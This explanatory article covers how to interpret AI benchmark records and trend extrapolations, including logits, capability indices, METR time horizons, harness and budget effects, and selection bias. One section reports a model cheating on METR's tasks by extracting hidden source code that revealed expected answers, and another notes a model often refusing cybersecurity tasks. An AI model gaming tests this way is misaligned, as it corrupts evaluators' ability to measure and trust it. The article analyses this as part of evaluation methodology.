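# Interpreting Record Results and Trend Extrapolation in AI Benchmark Performance

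## Benchmarks, scores and the scales on which progress is plotted

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. News of AI progress is mostly based on benchmark scores and comes in two forms. Either a new model sets a record, meaning a result strictly better than every earlier comparable result on the same benchmark, or somebody draws a line through the best results so far and extends it into the future. Many leading developers have also committed to using capability measurements to decide what safeguards their systems need, as Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

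Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) and Epoch AI both use ordinary test scores to produce widely followed series that cover years of progress. METR estimates how long a task can be before a model fails at it half the time. Epoch AI combines several dozen benchmarks into a single index.

### From tasks to a percentage

Testers run a model inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts and tools, handles its memory, and sets the number of attempts and the budget. The scoring rule marks the model's attempts at each task, and the score is usually the share of tasks solved. The score depends on the harness as well as the model, and changing the harness can change it a great deal. In a table of results from Epoch AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 22% of OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, in its plain setting and 58% with the largest reasoning budget tried.

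Percentages work well enough for comparing a few models on one test, but they are a poor scale for long trends because they cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100. On the same mathematics problems, GPT-4 scored 1% (March 2023), Claude 3.5 Sonnet 7% (June 2024), DeepSeek-R1 53% (January 2025) and GPT-5 87% (August 2025, at its medium setting). Plotted as percentages, the scores barely rise at first, then climb quickly, and then their growth starts to slow. Some of the acceleration may be real, but steady improvement would also produce an S-shaped curve on a scale with these limits.

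A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. GPT-4 and the later GPT-4o mini look equal on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, with scores of 92% and 91%, but they scored 1% and 7% on harder competition problems. According to Epoch AI, saturation usually takes one to three years. The usable range of scores can also be narrower than 0 to 100%, because guessing alone earns about 25% on four-option multiple choice and faulty questions can hold even a perfect model below 100%.

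### The logit

Statisticians often deal with the floor and ceiling by converting a success rate into odds and taking the logarithm. For a success rate p,

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A rate of 50% means even odds and a logit of 0. A rate of 73% means odds of about 2.7 to 1 and a logit of 0.99. Now take a model that goes from 90% to 96%. Its odds rise from 9 to 1 to 24 to 1, and its logit from 2.20 to 3.18. The first step is 23 percentage points and the second only 6, but on the logit scale they are almost the same size (0.99 and 0.98), because each multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

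The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), converts a logit back to a probability, and its graph is the S-curve. Suppose a series of models gains one logit a year, starting at −3. The yearly scores are then 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The largest yearly gain is 23 points and the last is 3, even though the gain in logits is the same every year.

The logit magnifies small differences between scores near 0% and 100%. On a test of 100 questions, going from 50 to 51 correct adds 0.04 to the logit, while going from 98 to 99 adds 0.70. One lucky answer or faulty question can therefore look like a large advance. At exactly 0% or 100% the logit is infinite, so analysts have to trim such scores before using them.

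### One scale for many tests

A logit still belongs to a single test, and no single test stays informative for long. A latent ability scale gets round this by placing models and tests on one common axis. "Latent" means that nobody observes the ability directly; analysts infer it from scores on many tests at once. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is such a scale, built from 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The model behind it comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who borrowed the idea from educational testing, where pupils sit exams of differing difficulty:

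expected score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here C is the model's ability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how fast scores rise with ability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, which have the same difficulty of 145.4 on the index. A model's ability must rise by about 35 index points to take its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but by only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The same percentage-point gain can therefore reflect different gains in ability on different benchmarks.

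A made-up case with two tests and three models shows how the linking works. For simplicity, both tests have a slope of 1.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – |
| B | 95% | 12% |
| C | – | 50% |

A and C have no test in common, but B took both. B's 95% on the easy test has a logit of about 3, so B is 3 units above that test. Its 12% on the hard test has a logit of about −2, so B is 2 units below that one, and the hard test is 5 units above the easy one. A is level with the easy test and C with the hard one, so C is 5 units more able than A, a gap that neither test alone could have measured. The model also predicts that A would score under 1% on the hard test and C over 99% on the easy one.

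That calculation used only differences, so the zero and the unit can be chosen freely. If A is set at 0, B is at 3 and C is at 5. If A is instead set at 130 and C at 150, each old unit becomes 4 points, B moves to 142, and the slope of both tests shrinks to 0.25, but every predicted score stays the same. Epoch AI makes a similar choice by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model with an ECI of 150 is not "15% more capable" than one with an ECI of 130. The scale also has no maximum.

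The fit estimates all abilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out models scored on three or fewer benchmarks because too little connected them to the rest. The fit relies heavily on two assumptions. The first is that a single number can represent a model's ability. Ho and colleagues call this an evident simplification, and they found that Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. The second is that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from shifting and stretching. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That equality depends on the assumed curve, and a different curve would space the same models somewhat differently.

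### Time horizons

An index value has no meaning outside its index, but METR's measure uses a familiar unit, human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the model is estimated to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones, speeding up a tool that simulates financial trades, takes about eight hours. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length (for 21 tasks researchers estimated it instead). The models then attempted each task about eight times. Where a task yields a graded result, a threshold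 set at human performance turns it into success or failure. For each model METR fits the curve

success probability = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%. This is the same formula as for the ECI, with the logarithm of human time in the place of difficulty, so the difficulty of a task comes from people and not from the models' own results.

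The 80% horizon follows from the same curve. Odds at 80% are 4 to 1, so with natural logarithms β(log h − log t) must equal ln 4, which gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A model with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and β = 0.8, for example, has a predicted success rate of 64% on one-hour tasks and 25% on eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 120 / 5.66, or about 21 minutes. The ratio of 5.66 is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

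Both horizons are calculated from the same two fitted numbers, h and β, so they are not separate measurements. Suppose a successor improves only on long tasks, and the new fit gives h = 180 minutes and β = 0.6. The 50% horizon has grown by half, but the 80% horizon has dropped to 18 minutes, even though the successor is no worse at any task. A co-author of the original paper, writing for METR, warns of this effect.

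According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is for people. They are often misread as the time a model can work by itself, but models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model has an even chance of completing every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

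The reference person is also someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, rather than an employee who knows the code. The figure applies to only one kind of work. When METR used the same method to test models on operating a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. The curve is least certain where a suite has few tasks long enough for the model to fail, and METR labelled values above 16 hours unreliable on the suite it was using in May 2026.

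### From points to a trend line

Trend charts usually leave out most models and show only the frontier, which is the best score so far at each date (the running maximum). In one edition of the ECI series, Epoch AI has o1-mini at 136.6 in September 2024, o1 at 142.7 that December, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 in March 2025 and o3 at 147.1 in April. A model released in February 2025 with a score of 140 would not have moved the frontier. Analysts disagree about which points to include in a trend, but they commonly plot the frontier models by release date and fit a straight line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Epoch AI's line for the ECI since September 2024 rises by 14 points a year.

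Kwa and colleagues estimated time horizons of 2 seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for o3, a 3,300-fold increase. On an ordinary axis, the early models would all lie flat along the bottom, so analysts plot the logarithm of the horizon. Equal vertical distances then represent increases by the same factor, and a straight line means exponential growth, as Lee (2026) notes about METR's chart in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

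The slope of such a line is easiest to express as a doubling time, the time in which the fitted trend multiplies its quantity by two. A doubling time of d days allows 365/d doublings in a year, so the yearly factor is 2^(365/d). Applied to the estimates of Kwa and colleagues, the conversion gives:

| Trend in the 50% horizon | Doubling time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, models of 2019–2025 | 207 days | 3.4 |
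| METR's tasks, models of 2024 | 143 days | 5.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to open-source software) | about 70 days | about 37 |

Modest-looking differences in doubling time, measured in days, mean large differences in yearly growth, because halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor. The doubling time in days is 365 divided by the base-2 logarithm of that factor, so tenfold growth a year means a doubling time of about 110 days.

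### How uncertain a point or a line is

Every score and slope here is an estimate from a limited sample. Its standard error is the typical amount the estimate would vary if testers repeated the measurement with a new sample of the same kind. For a score p on n independent tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so if a model solves half of 100 tasks, its score has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

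A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. For many estimates, it extends about two standard errors either way, here from 40% to 60%. Epoch AI reports 90% credible intervals for the ECI, which can be read more directly as ranges that contain the value with 90% probability, given the data and the model's assumptions.

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many artificial samples from the real data, refitting each time and measuring how much the result varies. For Claude Opus 4.5, this gave a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate of the long-run doubling time is much more precise, at 166 to 240 days, which is equivalent to growth by a factor of 4.6 to 2.9 per year. The slope of the trend can be more certain than the individual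 horizons because the errors in those horizons are largely correlated. If the suite's tasks happen to be easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, which shifts the trend line upward without changing its slope much.

A confidence interval around a fitted line shows the uncertainty in the line's position, which is an average, while a prediction interval is meant to contain a future observation. The prediction interval must be wider because individual models would scatter around the line even if its position were known perfectly. Suppose a trend line reaches 160 index points on a future date with a standard error of 1, and single results typically miss the line by 2. The 95% confidence interval for the line runs from 158 to 162. Combining the two errors gives √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2, so the 95% prediction interval for the next result runs from roughly 156 to 164.

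## Which results count as records

A record must be strictly better than earlier comparable results. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), for example, a model joins the frontier only if it scores higher than all previous releases, so a tie does not count. That rule is easy to apply, and disputes over records are mostly about whether the results are comparable. Two results are comparable if the testers used the same tasks, harness, budget, number of attempts, and rule for success. Readers also need to know when each result was produced, so they can put the results in order, and who ran the test.

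### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals an AI has to work out by playing. The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with people. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its Semi-Private games with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

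With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations (called compaction) so the model can keep using its earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
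| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the effort setting. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like test because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. It believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It also wants to keep people from building their own knowledge of a game into the harness. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known ARC-AGI-3 environment with a hand-crafted harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar environment.

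OpenAI had argued for the other harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and deploys them that way in its own products. When it retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth as many output tokens.

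These settings aren't specific to any game, so the objection to hand-crafted harnesses does not apply to them. The same interface can also suit some models better than others. After OpenAI published its results, The Decoder described a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. The Standard harness is still the better basis for ranking models, since it holds the software constant. The Provider Adapter gives a better idea of what a customer can get from Astra.

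ARC Prize calls both of Astra's scores state of the art, so Astra holds the record with either harness. Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* put 99.9% for Astra in the same row as 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and only a footnote mentioned Astra's different harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how widely the comparison with Sol spread, including through the outlet's own coverage. With the Standard harness, Astra still had a large lead, scoring about twice as high as Opus 5. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and labels each one.

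### Budgets and attempts

A model with more money, time or attempts can solve more tasks without being a better model. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) separates ability from resources unusually well because it gave every model the same problems and the same budget. Each model got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The benchmark has 68 conjectures from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

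Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, a score of 3%, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once, but its score remains 3% (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). The full set of attempts cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

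Astra's five solved problems are not a score, because its successful attempts on the three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384 each. These all exceeded the $300 limit, so they would not have counted even if Astra had succeeded on the first try. Also, the other four models got no extra attempts, so nobody knows how many problems they would have solved with them.

By October 29, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists these solutions in three groups: official runs, other attempts by Epoch AI, and work done elsewhere. Only the official runs affect a model's score. Counting all three groups would give 25%, while the best model's score was 3%.

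Benchmarks with fixed budgets measure them in different units. Epoch AI measures spending at each model's standard prices, so a price cut would let the same model do more work for $300. Other benchmarks limit the number of steps. On a test of recent browser vulnerabilities, OpenAI reported 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol, but noted in a footnote that a 300-turn limit had lowered Sol's score. Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits, which reduces Astra's advantage from about sevenfold to about threefold.

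The number of attempts can make as much difference. On SRE-Bench, where models reverse-engineer software, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. OpenAI published both figures for each model, so readers can compare their single-attempt scores. Most of its other scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning it tried several settings and reported the best result, which also makes a lucky high score more likely.

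### Full and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 tests agents that operate a desktop computer. Its 108 tasks are long workflows, such as filing an expenses claim from scattered receipts, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026), in *OSWorld 2.0*, check the final state of the computer against about 27 checkpoints per task and calculate two scores. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper that uses the benchmark, gives the formulas. If s is the share of the credit that an agent earns on a task, from 0 to 1, and there are N tasks, then

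partial score = 100 × (sum of all s) / N,

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N.

An agent that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a full completion rate of 0%.

XLANG Lab's best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. Less than three months later, OpenAI's launch table for Astra listed 72.6%, but that figure is a partial score. In the run that produced 20.6%, Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8%, so the change of scoring rule alone accounts for 34 of the 52 points between the two figures. The other 18 points don't measure improvement on the same test, because XLANG Lab used all 108 tasks in the benchmark's June release, while OpenAI used an 82-task subset of the August release that works offline.

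The choice of rule can also decide which model is ahead. In XLANG Lab's tests, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%), but Opus 4.7 fully completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 only 13.0%. XLANG Lab introduced partial credit because a pass-or-fail rule gives zero both to an agent that does nothing and to one that misses only the last check. Its primary measure is still full completion, which Epoch AI also uses for its chart of the benchmark. Partial credit is more informative when few agents finish any task, but full completion is the relevant figure for judging whether agents can do the work, because a person still has to find the error in an expense report with one wrong amount.

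Testers also have to decide how to count irregular runs. In *RSIAgent*, a task whose setup failed counts as zero, which lowers the score by up to 1.2 points on an 82-task set. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 often refuses tasks related to cybersecurity, so Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports results in which older Claude models took over when it refused. On SRE Bench, the score was 22.90% with this help and 10.69% when Vals AI counted every assisted task as a failure. A record set with this help would belong to the combination of models.

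### When a model cheats

The rule for success made the largest difference when METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task as intended. On one task Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in its standard type of harness. It calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

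| How METR scored cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Scoring cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules. This may understate its ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Scoring cheating as success may overstate its ability, because copying a leaked answer to a ten-hour task then counts the same as solving it.

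Leaving the attempts out is neutral only if Sol would have done as well on them as on the remaining attempts of similar length. It also left METR without data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Whether Sol set a record depends on this choice. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Either of the other estimates would have put Sol far ahead of both.

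METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, because they depended so heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. The two larger estimates also lie far outside the range in which its tasks give reliable results. An unnoticed cheating attempt counts as a success under all three rules. METR searches for suspicious runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people then review the runs it flags. It believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also influence how much models cheat.

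METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable way to judge risk, but because METR relied on the trend, its conclusion cannot serve as independent evidence that the trend continued.

### Dates and unreleased models

Which results count as records can depend on whether an analyst dates them by the model's release or by the score's publication. Suppose model A comes out in March, but nobody tests it until May, when its score of 60% is published. Model B comes out in April, and its score of 55% is published that month. An analyst who uses publication dates counts B's score as a record in April and A's as another in May. An analyst who uses release dates counts only A's score, as a record set in March.

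Such delays are common. METR added GPT-5 to its list of time horizons in the month the model was released, but it didn't add DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, until March. METR publishes an estimate only once the model is public, and it warns that a long time can pass between starting a measurement and publishing it. It also skips some models and tells readers not to assume that its list includes all of the most capable ones. The highest value on the list is therefore a record among the models METR has measured.

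Epoch AI dates models by release, which is public and easy to check, but developers have working models before then. Quanta Magazine reported that on August 1 OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by Astra. OpenAI did not release the model until September, so a chart by release date shows Astra at least a month after it could do this work.

A frontier that includes internal models and dates each model by when it finished training can never be lower than the frontier of released models, because every released model is also in the larger group and finished training before its release. If the delay before release were always two months, the frontier would move two months earlier and keep its slope. At the ECI's recent rate of 14 points a year, it would be about 2.3 points higher on any given date.

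Changes in the release delay also alter the slope. Suppose three models finish training six months apart and each scores 7 points higher than the last, a rate of 14 points a year. If the developer releases them one, two and four months after training, the first and third releases are 15 months apart, and the 14-point gain looks like 11.2 points a year. An analyst can create the opposite error by adding one unreleased model to the end of a chart of released ones, because that model is plotted earlier than it would be if it were dated by release. Anthropic includes unreleased models in its own version of the ECI, which matters for its estimate of whether progress has sped up.

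The internal frontier may be closer to what developers can do, but outsiders can rarely check it. Developers choose which internal results to announce, and a training date is hard to define when a company keeps training and adjusting a model until its release. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI acknowledged unsuccessful attempts on other major problems but did not disclose how many. Ten successes are impressive, but without the number of failures, readers cannot calculate a success rate to compare with another model's.

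### Self-reported and verified results

Developers report many benchmark scores themselves, and some benchmark organisations run their own tests as a check. ARC Prize counts a score as verified only if it comes from its official process and the hidden test set, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by remembering examples from its training data. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol did not meet that standard because OpenAI ran the test itself on public games. ARC Prize ran both September tests of Astra, so a reader can trust the 99.9% as a measurement and still object to comparing it with scores from another harness.

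When a lead is small, who reports the scores can matter a lot. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI gave partial scores of 72.6% for Astra and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5, a lead of 2.4 points. According to Steel.dev, a company that tracks published results, Anthropic reported 70.6% for Opus 5, while Snorkel AI, a research partner of the benchmark, measured 68.31%. These two scores for the same model differ by 2.3 points, almost as much as Astra's lead. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* also has a second entry for Opus 5 with the same effort and tool setting, at 77.67%. In late November, the leaderboard had no entry for Astra.

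Outside tests vary in how independent they are. METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it also says readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Readers can check results more directly when logs are published. ARC Prize releases model outputs, costs and scores for individual tasks from its public tests, and Epoch AI has released the code for FrontierMath Erdős and some of the transcripts.

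### What a record claim has to state

Someone who wants to check a record needs the following details:

- the exact version of the model and its reasoning setting;
- the release of the benchmark, the set of tasks and their number;
- the harness, including its tools and how it handles memory;
- the limits on money, time, steps or tokens;
- the number of attempts, and whether the score is a single run, an average or the best of several;
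- the rule for success, including how the testers scored partial work, cheating, refusals and failed setups;
- the dates of the model's release, the test and the publication;
- who ran the test, whether the developer had to approve the report, and where the logs are;
- the earlier result that the new one beats, with the same details.

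## Whether a new record shows a better model

Even in a fair comparison, a model can set a record by luck. Calling the new model better implies that it would also score higher on other questions of the same kind, which the record alone doesn't show. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. A model's true score is its average over the whole pool, and its benchmark score is only an estimate of that average.

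### How far a score can stray

The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving it takes four times as many questions. The second version of FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, has only 43 problems. Each problem is worth 2.3 percentage points, and a score near 50% has a standard error of 7.6 points.

The usual 95% interval assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, an approximation that is inaccurate on small tests. For a model that solves 42 of 43 problems, the interval runs from 93% to 102%. For a model that solves all 43, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the model could never fail a problem of this kind.

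Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests for which they knew the true scores. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions. For 42 correct answers out of 43, the Wilson interval is 88% to 99.6%. The Bayesian method first treats every true score from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. For 43 correct out of 43, it gives 92.0% to 99.9%.

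Miller also works out how large a test has to be. The smallest true difference that a comparison will usually detect is

δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n).

Here n is the number of questions, and K is the number of answers each model gives per question. The term ω² is the variance across questions of the gap between the two models' chances of success. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances due to randomness in each model's answers. The factor 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

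With Miller's illustrative values (ω² = 1/9, no randomness in the answers), detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. If each model's answers vary randomly with σ² = 1/6, a 43-problem test can reliably detect only differences of about 28 points or more. Averaging ten answers per problem would lower that threshold to about 16 points.

### Two models on the same questions

If two models answer the same questions, testers can compare them question by question. Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 questions and model B solves 52, with this overlap:

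| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 50 | 10 |
| A fails | 2 | 38 |

An analyst who knows only the two totals has to combine their standard errors as √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which gives 7 points. The 8-point lead could then easily be chance. But the models had the same outcome on 88 questions, and those questions do not favour either model. If A alone solves b questions and B alone solves c, the standard error of the paired difference is

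√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

If A alone solved 10 questions (b = 10) and B alone solved 2 (c = 2), the standard error is 3.4 points, and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from about 1 to 15 points. If A alone had solved 34 questions and B alone 26, the totals would still be 60 and 52, but the standard error would be 7.7 points. Two published percentages are therefore not enough to judge a small lead, and Miller asks that technical reports include paired differences.

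On a very small test, exact counting works better than the formula. Suppose a new model solves every FrontierMath problem that the old record holder solved, plus a few more. If the two models were equally good, each problem that only one of them solved would be equally likely to favor either model. The probability that all such problems would favor the same model is 6% for five problems and 3% for six. To meet the usual 5% standard, the new model therefore needs to solve at least six extra problems, a lead of 14 points.

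### Related questions

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, so a model that misunderstands one passage may get every question about it wrong. For an Anthropic model on DROP, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 when treating the questions as independent and 1.34, about three times as large, when grouping them by passage.

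If each source supplies m questions, and two questions from the same source have results with correlation ρ, the variance of the score grows by the factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. Across repeated draws of 100 problems from 100 templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The correlation between variants of the same template was about 0.74, so the factor is 7.7, and the 100 problems contain about as much information as 13 independent ones. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

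The effect is milder on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Standard errors can account for groups, as Miller's do, but a test with very few sources provides too little data to estimate how much sources differ. Qiu instead estimated the correlation within projects from the published results of ten earlier systems. This restored the intervals' coverage to 94–95%, even when all forty tasks came from a single project.

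### Why the best of several results is too high

So far the two models were fixed before the test. Records work differently, because people look at many results and single out the highest. Suppose ten equally good models each take a 100-question test on which their true score is 50%. Each result has a standard error of 5 points. Let x be the distance of a result above 50%, in standard errors, and Φ(x) the probability that a single result falls below x. The highest result falls below x only if all ten do, so if the errors are independent,

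P(highest < x) = Φ(x)¹⁰.

This probability is one half when Φ(x) = 0.933, which means x = 1.50. The average is slightly larger, because the highest result is sometimes far above the rest. Differentiating gives the density 10 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹, where φ is the normal density, and

average of the highest = ∫ x · 10 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54.

The best of the ten will therefore score about 57.7% on average, 7.7 points above its true level. The same calculation for other numbers of models gives:

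| Equally good models | Excess of the best, in standard errors | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 |

The excess is somewhat smaller if all ten models answer the same questions, because an easy set of questions helps every model equally. If the questions are spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two thirds of the variance in scores comes from randomness in the answers and one third from the choice of questions. Only the randomness in the answers makes the scores of ten equally good models differ, so the excess falls to about 6.3 points.

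On a fresh set of questions, the winner's expected score is 50%. If it scored 57.7% the first time, it has a 94% chance of scoring lower on the retest, even though the model has not changed and nobody has cheated. Its chance of coming first again is one in ten.

Real models differ in ability, so part of a high score usually survives. Suppose true scores have a mean of m and a standard deviation of τ, and each measurement has a standard error of s. If both follow normal distributions, a model that scored x should be expected to get

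m + (x − m) × τ² / (τ² + s²)

on a retest. Take a group with a mean of 50%, a standard error of 5 points and a best score of 60%. If the true scores don't differ at all, the expected retest is 50%. It is 55% if they have a standard deviation of 5 points, and 58% if they have one of 10. Analysts can estimate τ² by subtracting s² from the variance of the observed scores.

The selection effect matters little when the gap between models is large. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Opus 5 by more than 30 points on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. Picking the best of a hundred equally capable variants would not explain a gap of that size, even on a test of only 100 questions.

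### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model converts the votes into scores similar to chess ratings, which are used to rank the models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

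"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper about Chatbot Arena, mainly criticizes the leaderboard for letting some developers test many unreleased variants privately and then publish only the best. The contests collected for the paper between January and March 2025 included 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google.

The researchers then submitted two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had an interval of about 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 10 points, and identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average. Publishing only the higher score would then add about 6 points on average.

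LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the difference between the two scores is statistical noise because their confidence intervals overlap. The difference is noise, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from it.

The size of the advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues also simulated it, and their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage but about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread between variants. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. If 3,000 votes give a standard error of about 5 points, that estimate fits the table above, where the best of 50 equal models gains 2.25 standard errors.

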